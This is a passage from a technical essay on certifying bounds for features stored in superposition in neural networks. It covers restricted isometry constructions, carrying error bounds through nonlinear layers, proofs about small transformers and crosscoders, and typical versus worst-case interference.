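where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The last term is at most kρ because the absolute values of x add up to at most √k. Any U gives a valid bound, and a semidefinite program finds the best one. Cancelling all the overlaps with U brings back Gershgorin's bound, so the best U is at least as good.

However, the improvement is limited. Let X be any matrix with no negative eigenvalues, a trace of 1, and entries whose absolute values add up to at most k. The sum of the entrywise products of G and X is a lower limit on the bound, whatever U is. If X is a suitable mixture of I/m and G/m, and k is not very large, this sum exceeds 1 by at least k − 1 times the Welch bound. In the running example, the program therefore cannot prove that δₖ is below 0.0151(k − 1), however the directions are arranged. It can prove δₖ < 0.707 only up to k = 47, which covers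 23 active features. Gershgorin's bound already achieves this for the mutually unbiased bases.

Anatoli Juditsky and Arkadi Nemirovski proposed a linear program that certifies exact recovery without using δₖ. It relies on the nullspace property. As Tillmann and Pfetsch explain, ℓ1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse input if and only if, for every nonzero h with Ah = 0, the k largest absolute entries of h add up to less than half the total. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the largest possible share is NP-hard, but a sufficient condition is easier to check. Let Y be any d-by-m matrix. Since Ah = 0, we have

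h = (I − YᵀA)h.

So h is a combination of the columns of I − YᵀA, weighted by the entries of h. If the k largest absolute entries in each column add up to less than 1/2, then the k largest absolute entries of h add up to less than half the sum of all its absolute entries, and recovery is guaranteed. A linear program can search for the best Y.

The columns of Y are readout vectors, and I − YᵀA is the matrix of their reading errors with the signs reversed. The certificate is therefore closely related to the accuracy of linear readouts, except that it requires the k largest entries in each column to have a small sum, while accurate readings require this of each row. Setting Y to a suitable multiple of A gives Tropp's condition, μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1, so the linear program certifies every k that satisfies that condition.

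The same limit applies as for linear readouts, because YᵀA has rank at most d and the trace-and-rank argument works for columns as well as rows. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, no choice of A and Y can satisfy the condition for 34 or more active features. The mutually unbiased bases satisfy it for 32. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, both programs can certify recovery for only on the order of √d active features, although most random dictionaries support recovery for nearly d/log m. The programs are also large. In the running example, the semidefinite program has about two billion unknowns and the linear program has 268 million.

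### Directions that come with a proof

One can avoid certification by choosing the directions so that one can prove the property mathematically. In a 2007 blog post, Terence Tao asked for such explicit constructions, which generate the matrix's entries deterministically in time polynomial in its size, and for faster ways to verify a given matrix.

For a long time, constructions only reached k of about √d, because they relied on small coherence and Gershgorin's bound, and the Welch bound limits what that approach can prove. In 2011, Jean Bourgain and colleagues were the first to pass this square-root barrier. They used directions with complex entries built from quadratic polynomials modulo a prime. The overlaps between these directions all have size 1/√d or zero, so using only their sizes gives no better result, but the researchers used number theory to show that many of the overlaps cancel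 when added. They proved that the sums of any two separate groups of directions have a small inner product relative to the sizes of the groups, which implies a small δₖ.

The gain was tiny. Kümmerle and Mixon list the first exponent, the power of d that k can reach, as 1/2 + 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Later refinements raised the added term to 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and then, in 2022, to 8.2 × 10⁻⁸. At a width of 4,096, the 2022 term would increase k by less than one part in a million.

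A larger improvement would follow from an unproved conjecture in number theory. The Paley graph has one point for each number modulo a prime, and two points share an edge if their difference is a perfect square modulo that prime. The edges look random, and the conjecture states that the number of edges within small groups of points stays close to the number expected by chance. Bandeira, Mixon and Moreira showed in 2017 that, if the conjecture is true, an equiangular tight frame built from the Paley graph has the restricted isometry property at sparsity levels above √d. The frame has only twice as many features as dimensions.

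In 2018, David Gamarnik gave a reason why constructions with far more features are difficult. He supposes that an explicit dictionary has d of order (log m)² and satisfies the restricted isometry property for k somewhat above √d. He then colours each pair of features by whether their overlap is above 1/(2√d), below −1/(2√d), or in between.

- If s features all have pairwise overlaps above 1/(2√d), giving each the value 1 stretches the squared length by a factor of more than 1 + (s − 1)/(2√d). The restricted isometry property forbids this once s is larger than about 2√d.
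- If all the overlaps are below −1/(2√d), the same input would have a negative squared length once s exceeds 2√d + 1, which is impossible.
- If all the overlaps lie in between, the trace-and-rank argument limits s to about 4d/3.

Any group of features whose pairs all have the same colour has size at most of order (log m)², so the dictionary gives an explicit three-colour Ramsey graph. Random colourings achieve this easily, but mathematicians had sought an explicit construction for decades. This obstacle arises only with enormous numbers of features. With d = (ln m)², a width of 4,096 would correspond to about 6 × 10²⁷ features.

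### Reaching an exponent of 2/3

In November 2026 Kümmerle and Mixon reached k = d^(2/3 − o(1)) with the few well-spread large overlaps described earlier. The o(1) term tends to zero as d grows.

The directions come from a graph. Its points are all lists of four numbers modulo p, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Two points share an edge if their difference (x, y, z, r) satisfies x² + y² + z² − r² = 0 modulo p. The graph is so regular that one eigenspace of its adjacency matrix provides a unit vector for each of the p⁴ points, in a space of (p − 1)(p² + 1) dimensions. The overlap between two of these vectors is about 1/p in size if their points share an edge, and about 1/p² otherwise.

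The full set of vectors contains groups with too many large overlaps. A theorem of Zahl implies that these groups come from points along certain lines and points on certain pairs of conic curves. Kümmerle and Mixon therefore keep only the points on the graph of a cubic function and on L shifted copies of it. A line meets this selection in at most 3L points and a conic in at most 6L. This limits the number of large overlaps among any s of the remaining vectors to about L·s^(3/2), for s up to p².

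The proof sets L to about log p and k to about p²/(log p)⁶. The number of features is then roughly d(ln d)/3, so the ratio of features to dimensions grows very slowly. For p = 19, the construction gives 13,718 features in 6,516 dimensions, but k is less than 1. k exceeds √d only when d is above about 10⁶⁰. The theorem therefore describes growth rates but gives no usable guarantee for a layer of realistic size.

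The proof that 2/3 is the limit for methods that ignore signs begins by replacing every overlap with its absolute value and assuming that all eigenvalues of every k-by-k block of G − I then lie between −Δ and Δ.

1. In each row, the squares of the k − 1 largest overlaps add up to at most Δ². Every other overlap in the row is therefore at most Δ/√(k − 1).
2. Giving every feature in a block the same value shows that the average overlap in the block is at most Δ/(k − 1). Averaging over all blocks gives the same limit for the whole table.
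3. Together, these facts limit the average squared overlap to roughly Δ²/k^(3/2) when features are numerous. The Welch argument requires it to be at least about 1/d, so k^(3/2) can be at most about Δ²d.

For the running example, the exact inequality can prove δₖ < 0.707 only up to k = 173, compared with 47 for Gershgorin's bound, and it does not guarantee that any arrangement reaches 173. Kümmerle and Mixon also prove that their dictionaries lose the property beyond d^(2/3), so a better argument about the same matrices would not help. They leave open whether an explicit construction can go further by combining a few large overlaps with the cancellation that Bourgain and colleagues used.

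### Using designed directions in a network

Gross suggested to Filan that one might have to choose near-perpendicular vectors systematically and rearrange the network to fit them, which would mean using such constructions in practice. A proof could then rely on a theorem about the directions instead of computing on them. But a trained network already has feature directions, and they are part of how it works. Rotating all of them together leaves every overlap unchanged, but moving them relative to one another changes the network's readings and usually its behaviour.

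Mutually unbiased bases are more suitable here than the Kümmerle–Mixon construction, although the latter is the most advanced. Dictionaries for language models often have 8 to 32 times as many features as dimensions. The mutually unbiased bases provide more than enough directions for this, while the Kümmerle–Mixon construction provides only about twice as many directions as dimensions at widths of a few thousand. The bases also suit a network's linear readouts better because their coherence is only 1/64, whereas the large overlaps in the Kümmerle–Mixon construction make linear readings inaccurate.

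A designer could set these directions before training and let the network learn which feature to assign to each. This might reduce performance somewhat, because a network may benefit from giving related features overlapping directions. If training then moved the directions slightly, the guarantee would weaken gradually. If every unit direction stays within a distance η of its designed position, each overlap changes by at most 2η, so the reading error with k active features is at most k(1/64 + 2η). For 16 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, η can be up to about 0.008.

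Checking this condition takes one comparison per feature, or about 2.7 × 10⁸ multiplications, instead of the 9 × 10¹² needed for the whole table of pairs. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its square. The known arrangement makes this shortcut possible, but training has to keep every direction close to its designed position, with a deviation of no more than 0.8 percent of the direction's length.

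## Carrying the bound through nonlinear layers

The bounds so far apply to readings from one layer. Those readings feed neurons, whose outputs feed further layers, so a proof about the network's behaviour has to cover what happens to every k-sparse input at each of these steps. The row-sum argument still gives an exact answer for a single neuron, but it generally doesn't when a later layer combines the outputs of several neurons.

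### One neuron

For a neuron with weight vector w and bias b, the input to the activation function is

b + Σ xⱼ⟨w, aⱼ⟩,

which is a linear readout plus a constant. Let R be the sum of the k largest absolute values among the ⟨w, aⱼ⟩. For feature values between −1 and 1, the neuron's input can take every value from b − R to b + R and no others. If values lie between 0 and 1, the range runs from b − N to b + P, where P and N are the separate sums for positive and negative terms, as before. ReLU never decreases, so it maps the ends of this range to the ends of the output range. GELU, another common activation function, dips slightly below zero, so the calculation must also check the bottom of the dip.

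With these ranges, the proof can handle some neurons exactly. If b + R is at most 0, a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every k-sparse input, and the proof can leave it out. If b − R is at least 0, the neuron is linear on all of these inputs. Consecutive linear steps don't loosen the bound, because the proof can multiply their matrices together and sort each row of the product. The only difficult neurons are those that are on for some sparse inputs and off for others.

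### Two neurons

Take the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, with values between 0 and 1 and at most two features active. Let two ReLU neurons without biases have a₁ and a₂ as their weight vectors, and suppose that the next layer adds their outputs. Their inputs are

y₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2 and y₂ = x₂ − x₁/2 − x₃/2.

Each neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its output ranges from 0 to 1, and adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2 on the sum of the outputs. The true maximum is 1. If both neurons are on, their outputs add up to (x₁ + x₂)/2 − x₃, which is at most 1. If only one is on, the sum is that neuron's output, also at most 1. The sum could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1 on the same input, but the first neuron outputs 1 only when feature 1 is active alone, and then the second neuron's input is −1/2 and its output is 0.

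If the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the combined range of −1 to 1 is exact, because a single active feature can turn either neuron fully on while the other stays off. The loss therefore depends on the later weights as well as on the overlaps.

Bounding each neuron's range separately can make the next layer's bound very loose. Suppose 16,384 neurons each read a different feature without interference, with outputs of at most 1, and the next layer adds them all up. With 32 active features the sum is at most 32, but the separate ranges allow 16,384, which is 512 times as much. The ranges also don't record that only a few neurons can be on together, so a proof that passes only ranges to the next layer can no longer use sparsity there.

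### Why the exact joint worst case is hard

A squared activation function connects this problem to the restricted isometry property. If the layer has d neurons and each squares one of the d activations, their outputs sum to the squared length of Ax. For k-sparse inputs of length 1, δₖ is by definition the furthest this sum can be from 1. A fast method for finding the sum's exact range would therefore also compute δₖ quickly, but computing δₖ is NP-hard.

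Sorting fails here because the squared length contains a term 2xᵢxⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for every pair of active features, so whether adding a feature increases the squared length depends on which others are already active.

ReLU neurons are no easier, even without interference. For features that are on or off, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) is 1 if features i and j are both active and 0 otherwise. Any graph can be represented by giving its points mutually perpendicular feature directions and each edge one such neuron. The sum of the outputs then counts the edges between active points. Over k-sparse inputs, its maximum is k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Because the directions are perpendicular, every feature is read perfectly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the nonlinearity.

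### Removing interference with a threshold

Nonlinearity can also help by removing interference from inactive features. Suppose each feature has its own neuron to read it, with a bias of −τ and a ReLU. If the interference on an inactive feature never exceeds τ, its neuron outputs exactly zero. The bias also lowers the reading of an active feature by τ. With the mutually unbiased bases and 8 active features, interference on an inactive feature is at most 8/64, so τ = 0.125 is enough. An active feature with value 1 then produces an output between 0.77 and 0.98, and one with a value below 0.23 can produce an output of zero.

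Exact zeros are worth this drawback because small errors add up across features. If the thresholds left an error of only 0.001 on each of the 65,535 other features, and every overlap were 1/64, those errors could together shift a reading in the next layer by 1.02. With exact zeros, only active features have errors, so the next layer receives a k-sparse input and the row-sum bound applies again.

For on-off features, two ReLUs can remove the error from active features as well. The function

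(ReLU(y − t₁) − ReLU(y − t₂))/(t₂ − t₁)

is 0 when the reading y is at most t₁ and 1 when it is at least t₂. With 16 active features from the mutually unbiased bases, inactive features read at most 16/64 and active ones at least 49/64. Setting t₁ = 24/64 and t₂ = 41/64 restores every value to exactly 0 or 1, and does so even if some other source adds an error of up to 0.125. The error then starts from zero again at every layer, however deep the network is.

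This scheme needs one or two neurons per feature, which is up to 131,072 neurons in the running example. A sparse autoencoder has that many units, but a layer with fewer neurons than features has to remove errors in some other way.

### Conditions for many layers

When feature values vary continuously, thresholds can identify the active features correctly but leave errors in their values that carry into the next layer. Vardan Papyan, Yaniv Romano and Michael Elad, whose condition for one convolutional layer appeared earlier, analyzed how such errors can propagate through the layers. In their model, the data are a sparse combination of directions from a first dictionary, the list of feature values is a sparse combination of directions from a second dictionary, and so on. A network whose weights match these dictionaries recovers the lists one after another, using one neuron per feature.

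Let ε be the length of the error arriving from the previous layer. Each layer must then satisfy the earlier threshold condition, with a term for this error subtracted:

k < ½(1 + x_min/(μx_max)) − ε/(μx_max),

where x_min and x_max are again the smallest and largest sizes of the active values.

The error that the layer passes on follows from adding up three contributions to each active feature's reading. The incoming error contributes at most ε, interference at most (k − 1)μx_max, and the bias τ. With k active features, the length of the total error is at most

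√k(ε + (k − 1)μx_max + τ).

The error bound grows quickly because τ must exceed kμx_max + ε to zero out the inactive features. If each layer has 4 active features with values of 1 and a coherence of 1/64, and the data contain no noise, the error bound is 0.22 after the first layer and 1.09 after the second. The condition on k then allows 32 active features at the first layer, 18 at the second and none at the third. A hard threshold, which leaves a value unchanged if it passes, avoids the error that the bias adds, but the guarantee still fails at the fourth layer.

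Papyan and colleagues also analysed a network that runs ℓ1-minimisation at every layer. Without noise, it recovers each list exactly whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ), so interference causes no error that could build up across layers. With noise, its error bound is still multiplied by a factor at each layer.

In 2018 Romano, Aviad Aberdam, Jeremias Sulam and Elad extended the analysis to adversarial noise, meaning small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier fail. If the error in the final feature vector has length at most ε, the score of a linear classifier with weight vector v changes by at most ‖v‖ε. No permitted change can alter the decision if the score is further than that from the boundary. In their theory and in experiments on three image datasets, ℓ1-minimisation at each layer was more robust than thresholding.

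### Computing with features in superposition

These conditions concern recovering features already present in the data. A network also computes new features from old ones. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many new features a network can compute with fewer neurons than features. Their features are on or off, and their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 when both features are active.

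A threshold guarantee may be too weak to carry a bound through nonlinear layers. Two features can each be separable by a threshold on a linear reading, but with gaps so small that no single ReLU layer makes their AND separable. If every reading is within a small enough ε of the true value, a single ReLU layer can make the AND separable. Accurate readings are therefore more useful than correct thresholds for a proof that continues into later layers.

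The obvious network uses one neuron for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability (log m)²/√d. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it is on only when at least two features in its subset are active. About (log m)⁴ neurons are connected to both features in any given pair, and averaging their outputs gives the AND of that pair. A third active feature affects few of these neurons when d is large, so it changes the average only slightly.

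When k is fixed and the input features are not in superposition, the width needed for an error of ε is 1/ε² times a power of log m. When the input features are in superposition, the width needed rises to about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

Repeating this over many layers would make the errors grow, so Hänni and colleagues alternate it with error-correction layers. Such a layer reduces the interference by a large logarithmic factor if the interference starts no larger than order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and m is at most about d^1.5. The full network can imitate any circuit of AND-like steps whose depth is polynomial in m, with a width of about m^(2/3)k².

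Two conditions limit how useful this result is for a proof about every sparse input. At most k features may be active at every intermediate step as well as at the start, and the result holds for all but a negligible fraction of such inputs. The required width is also large at realistic sizes. Even without the logarithmic factors, m^(2/3)k² is about 1.7 million for the running example, far more than its 65,536 features. For that m, the formula gives a width below m only for k up to 6.

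Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, construct narrower networks that make no errors. These networks compute m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. The construction also removes errors without using a neuron for each feature.

1. Give each feature a random subset of the n neurons. The activation of a neuron is the number of active features whose subsets contain it, so every correct activation is a whole number.
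2. Estimate each feature by averaging the neurons in its subset. With few active features, interference stays well below 1/2, so a threshold at 1/2 would recover every feature exactly.
3. Rearrange the estimates as the computation requires and encode them again in n neurons. All these steps are linear, so one can multiply their matrices in advance into a single n-by-n matrix. The long list of m estimates never appears in the network.
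4. The resulting activations are within 1/4 of the correct whole numbers. A few ReLUs with biases round them off, neuron by neuron.

Steps 3 and 4 are enough to permute the features. To compute an AND, the network sends both inputs to the same subset of neurons and gives those neurons a bias of −1. This works well when each input is used in few ANDs. Inputs used in many ANDs need separate treatment.

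The main theorem assumes that at most two features are active. Adler and Shavit extend it to k active features by increasing the width by a factor of k·2^k·log m. For 32 active features, k·2^k alone is 1.4 × 10¹¹, so the guarantee is useful only for very sparse inputs.

Their lower bound comes from counting weight settings. If a network can perform any permutation of m features, depending on its weights, then each of the m! permutations needs a different setting, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. With a constant number of bits per weight and n² weights per layer, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can represent exponentially many. For 65,536 features, the bound is about 954,000 bits, and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so counting does not rule out computation at the size of the running example.

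Both papers construct the weights directly instead of training a network. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same routing of inputs to shared subsets in small networks trained in the usual way. However, a proof about a particular trained network still has to start from that network's weights.

### Proofs about small transformers

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, a component that weights the four positions and copies information from them. The width was 32, so the 64 possible numbers were in superposition. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies to certify as much of that accuracy as possible with less computation than checking every input.

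The table gives the average result of some of these strategies.

| Strategy | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Loop over triples of numbers | 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Loop over pairs | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Loop over pairs, cruder combination of terms | 2 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank approximation of two matrices, with the best error bounds | 2 × 10⁶ | 61.0% |
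| The same approximation with the simplest error bounds | 4 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The second strategy saves a factor of about four million and loses less than 5 percentage points. It works because the attention head outputs a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, it's enough to check sequences that contain at most one other value, because the behaviour on any mixture lies between these extremes.

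The third and fourth rows differ in how they handle the loss from combining ranges. Suppose a score is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the budget allows looping over only two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid lower bound but may use different values of y in each, just as the two-neuron example used two different inputs. If g depends mostly on y, one can move g's average over z into f before minimising. The part that depends on y is then minimised together with f, and only the small remainder is bounded separately. This change alone doubles the certified accuracy with about the same compute.

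Cruder proofs fail because they accumulate many small errors with no known pattern. In these models, the matrix that determines attention is nearly rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. It is the product of four matrices. If a proof approximates each one separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large, and it certifies only a trivial accuracy.

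The same effect occurs when ten large square matrices with independent normal entries are multiplied together, each scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector. Each matrix can at most double a vector's length, so multiplying the worst cases gives a bound of 1,024. The product stretches no vector by more than about 5.3 times, because the output of one matrix almost never points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

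Multiplying the matrices out avoids this loss, and Gross told Filan that this would be computationally feasible even in large networks. But when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, the proof has to cover all the ways those steps could interact, and the computation required approaches that of running the network on every input.

### Checking features in pairs

The attention models were simple enough for people to write each proof by hand. In 2025 Gross proposed a way to generate proofs from crosscoders, the multi-layer autoencoders that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

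*Measuring Nonlinear Feature Interactions in Sparse Crosscoders* (Gross and Agrawal, 2025) sets out the proof. It stores the feature values for every data point, calculates the loss that the crosscoder predicts from them, and then bounds, layer by layer, how far the real network can depart from this prediction. A separate calculation for every data point at each layer would save no computation, so the proof calculates each feature's effect separately and adds the effects up. This is accurate only if the features hardly interact, which for a ReLU layer means that the ReLU of a sum is close to the sum of the ReLUs.

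The proof bounds the departure from this assumption by checking features in pairs. At each neuron, it treats the feature with the largest contribution as the neuron's input and counts every other active feature as an error. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so by the triangle inequality the total error is at most the sum of the absolute contributions of those other features. With n features, the proof takes about as much computation as running the network n² times. For 65,536 features this is about 4.3 billion runs, so the proof saves work only on a dataset with more than 4.3 billion points.

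Bounding each feature separately takes less computation but gives poor bounds, because every other active feature counts as an error at full strength. Gross noted that with 100 active features, there are 99 such error terms. Where three features matter at the same neuron, the proof can include a check of triples, but there are so many triples that this is practical only in selected places.

The proposal targets the average loss on a dataset, so it need not cover combinations absent from the data. Gross and Agrawal suggest that pairs that interact strongly but rarely occur together might help find adversarial examples. For one neuron, the row-sum method can cover such pairs too. It sorts the absolute values of the neuron's inner products with the feature directions and adds up the second through the kth largest. For feature values between −1 and 1, this sum is the largest total contribution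 the non-dominant features can make on any k-sparse input.

The approach works only if neurons respond mainly to one feature at a time. In the running example, a neuron with a random weight vector of length 1 doesn't meet this condition. On its worst input with 32 active features, the largest contribution from any one feature is about 4 percent of the total.

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, published in June 2026, carried out the proposal on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. If εₗ is the error at layer l and K is the most that the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs, the recursion is

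εₗ ≤ K·εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

The new error includes the interactions between features. In an ordinary crosscoder with 1,536 features, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30 percent of the total absolute contribution to a neuron, so most of the input counted as error. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features' contributions. The dominant feature's share rose to 60 percent with almost no drop in reconstruction accuracy, and to 80 percent with a 20 percent higher reconstruction loss.

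Another test measured how much of the network's computation the dominant features account for. It removed all but the dominant feature at each neuron in one middle layer, separately for every word. An ordinary crosscoder kept 10 percent of the performance it had with all its features, and one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63 percent.

The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. One reason is that the factor K in the recursion compounds, as the worst cases of the random matrices do. Another is that the proof is incomplete for attention and for layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. For attention, the researchers have a partial decomposition in which only a few pairs of features interact strongly. They also generalise the method beyond one dominant feature by treating several of the largest contributions jointly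 and counting the rest as errors. The work required for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features treated jointly.

### Bound propagation and branching

In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) instead used a verification algorithm to prove that small networks are correct on every sparse input, with no error term. Each network receives d measurements Ax and must determine which of the m features are active. They trained networks for 30, 40 and 50 features, on inputs with exactly 5 active features, each with a value between a fixed minimum and 1.

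The algorithm keeps track of how neurons depend on the same input, which separate ranges do not. If a neuron's input y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its ReLU output is at most u(y − l)/(u − l). This bound is linear in y, so one can substitute the formula for y in terms of the feature values and add the bounds for several neurons before maximising. In the two-neuron example, l is −1 and u is 1, and the sum of the outputs is at most

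(y₁ + y₂)/2 + 1 = (x₁ + x₂)/4 − x₃/2 + 1.

Its maximum is 1.5, halfway between the true value of 1 and the bound of 2 from separate ranges. Maximising a linear expression over sparse inputs requires only the sorting step from the row-sum argument. Bunel and colleagues use a version of this step that picks exactly k features and enforces the minimum value.

If a bound is too loose, the algorithm branches by splitting the inputs into cases according to which feature is the next active one, and bounds each case separately. In the two-neuron example, if the active features are 1 and 3, the second neuron is always off and the bound falls to 1. If they are 1 and 2, both neurons' inputs lie between −1/2 and 1 and the bound is 4/3. Once all the active features are fixed, the algorithm can split the ranges of their values further. It also tests sample inputs in each case, so it may find a counterexample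 instead of finishing the proof.

Verification took from seconds to hours, and was slower with fewer measurements, which require a more strongly nonlinear network. Proving that an inactive feature is never reported took longer than proving that an active feature is always reported. With 50 features, fixing one as active leaves about 212,000 possible active sets, while fixing it as inactive leaves 1.9 million. Training the measurement matrix together with the network made verification faster, especially in the harder cases.

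In one comparison with 30 features, 15 measurements and active values of at least 0.5, the network was correct on every input, while a search found an input on which ℓ1-minimisation failed. The network had an advantage because its training used the minimum value, which standard ℓ1-minimisation ignores. Bunel and colleagues also verified a network for 15 features in which 4 of the 9 measurements indicated only whether a sum exceeded a threshold. Verification took relatively long for such a small problem because each bound required more computation.

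The largest of these problems has 2.1 million active sets, few enough to list. In the running example, the method could succeed only if the bounds became tight after very little branching. Fixing one active feature gives 65,536 cases, fixing two gives 2 billion, and fixing three gives about 5 × 10¹³, and each case needs its own pass through the network.

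## How loose the bound becomes as more features are active, and how to tighten it

For a linear readout, the row sum gives the worst reading error exactly. Most inputs cause much smaller errors, and the gap widens as more features become active. With random directions in the running example, the worst input with 32 active features shifts a reading by 1.87, while an ordinary one shifts it by about 0.09. To close this gap, a proof has to use more information about the inputs, or the layer has to use better directions.

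### Worst and typical active sets

The overlaps between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d. If k active features and their values of 1 or −1 are chosen independently of the directions, the interference at one readout is a sum of k independent terms of either sign, so it is typically about √(k/d) in size.

The worst active set consists of the k features with the largest overlaps, which are around √(2 ln(m/k)) standard deviations in size, and the values have the signs that make all the terms add up. The worst interference is therefore roughly

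k√(2 ln(m/k)/d).

Dividing this by √(k/d) gives a ratio of √(2k ln(m/k)). It grows slightly more slowly than √k, because the logarithm shrinks as k rises.

| Active features, k | Coherence bound, kμ | Row sum (exact worst case) | Typical interference, √(k/d) | Row sum ÷ typical | Largest error over all readings, one typical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.031 | 8 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.044 | 11 | 0.19 |
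| 16 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.063 | 16 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 1.87 | 0.088 | 21 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 0.125 | 28 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 0.177 | 38 | 0.78 |

The last column matters because all 65,536 readouts have to be correct on the same input. The largest of their errors is usually about 4.4 times the typical one, or 0.39 at k = 32. A standard upper bound on the average largest error, √(2k ln(2m)/d), gives 0.43. With 52 active features, about half of all active sets keep every error below 0.5, whereas cumulative coherence certifies only 6 active features.

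The ratio of 21 at k = 32 is the product of two factors. The overlaps in the worst set are about 3.7 times their usual size, and the matching signs contribute a further factor of √32, or about 5.7. *Beyond Nyquist* (2009), a paper on sampling signals that contain few frequencies, uses the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps between one direction and an active set, which separates the two factors. This is the typical interference when the set is fixed and only the signs are random. It is 0.33 for the worst set of 32 features and 0.088 for a random one.

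Better directions can remove only the first factor. With mutually unbiased bases, the worst error at k = 32 is 0.5 and the typical error is 0.086, so the worst is still 5.8 times the typical.

### Two kinds of looseness

The coherence bound exceeds the true worst case by a factor that rises from 1.5 at k = 4 to 1.9 at k = 128. More computation can remove this kind of looseness, and for a single linear readout, sorting each row removes all of it. After several nonlinear layers, the looseness can be much larger and take much more computation to remove.

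The true worst case can also be an input that never occurs. In the table, this second kind of looseness rises from a factor of 8 to a factor of 38, and it is the larger problem at every k. Computation on the weights cannot remove it, because the weights do not determine which inputs the network will receive. Whether it counts as looseness depends on the purpose of the proof. If the proof must cover an attacker who controls the inputs, 1.87 is the right figure.

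### A guarantee for one active set at a time

Vompa's theorem makes the typical case precise. It assumes the feature directions are independent and uniformly random, and that the active set and the values do not depend on those directions. The proof has four steps.

1. Fix the values and one feature i. Its interference is the sum of xⱼUⱼ over the other active features, where the overlaps Uⱼ = ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.
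2. The even moments of each Uⱼ are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d. For any λ, the average of exp(λUⱼ) is therefore at most exp(λ²/2d).
3. Multiplying these averages together and applying Markov's inequality with the best λ shows that the interference reaches ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2Σxⱼ²)). The sum of squares is at most k, because no value exceeds 1 in size.
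4. There are m readings, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 2m exp(−dε²/2k), the bound used earlier for the running example.

Keeping this below a failure probability p requires

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p).

This gives the earlier figure of about 4,200 dimensions for 32 active features. The width grows in proportion to k instead of k². The full theorem also allows for random noise, which takes up part of the tolerance. But the noise must be independent of everything else, and the part of a layer's activations that a sparse autoencoder misses may not be independent.

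Vompa compared the theory with simulations of dictionaries with 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The simulated failure rate approached a normal approximation as failures became rare. In the running example, the approximation gives a failure probability of about 0.001, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 0.015. A failure rate of 1 percent requires a width of about 3,500 under the approximation.

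Someone might hope to get a uniform guarantee by adding up the failure probabilities of all the active sets. This works, but it brings back the quadratic width. There are about (em/k)ᵏ active sets. Each has 2ᵏ extreme choices of values, because interference is linear in the values and so is largest when they are all 1 or −1. To make the total failure probability at most p, the logarithm in the formula has to absorb all these cases:

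d ≥ (2k/ε²)(k ln(2em/k) + ln(2m/p)).

The leading term is now 2k² ln(m/k)/ε². In the running example, the required width rises from 4,200 to about 80,000. The exact row sums of random directions need about 65,000, so the addition loosens the bound only a little. The near-quadratic lower bound of Garg and colleagues implies that the extra factor of k reflects a real need for more width.

Vompa's probability also covers the random draw of the dictionary, so the theorem certifies nothing about a trained dictionary. For example, a random draw could give two features the same direction, and the resulting dictionary would misread one of them on every input where only the other is fully active. The theorem allows for such a dictionary because drawing one is unlikely.

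### What trained dictionaries look like

Sparse autoencoders usually have far more active features than a worst-case bound can cover. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features with 32 active at once to 131,072 features with 128 active. One model has a width of 4,096, and its dictionary of 65,536 features had 128 active. The last row of the table uses these sizes, and even a typical set of equally strong features there causes an error of 0.78 somewhere.

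Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with a width of 2,304, and allowed 60 to 120 active features. With 100 active features, the cosine similarity between each feature direction and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.33 in a standard autoencoder. The same number of random directions at that width would average about 0.09, so training had placed related features much closer together than chance would. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite of artificial features, measures superposition with the same average but takes the absolute value of each cosine similarity.

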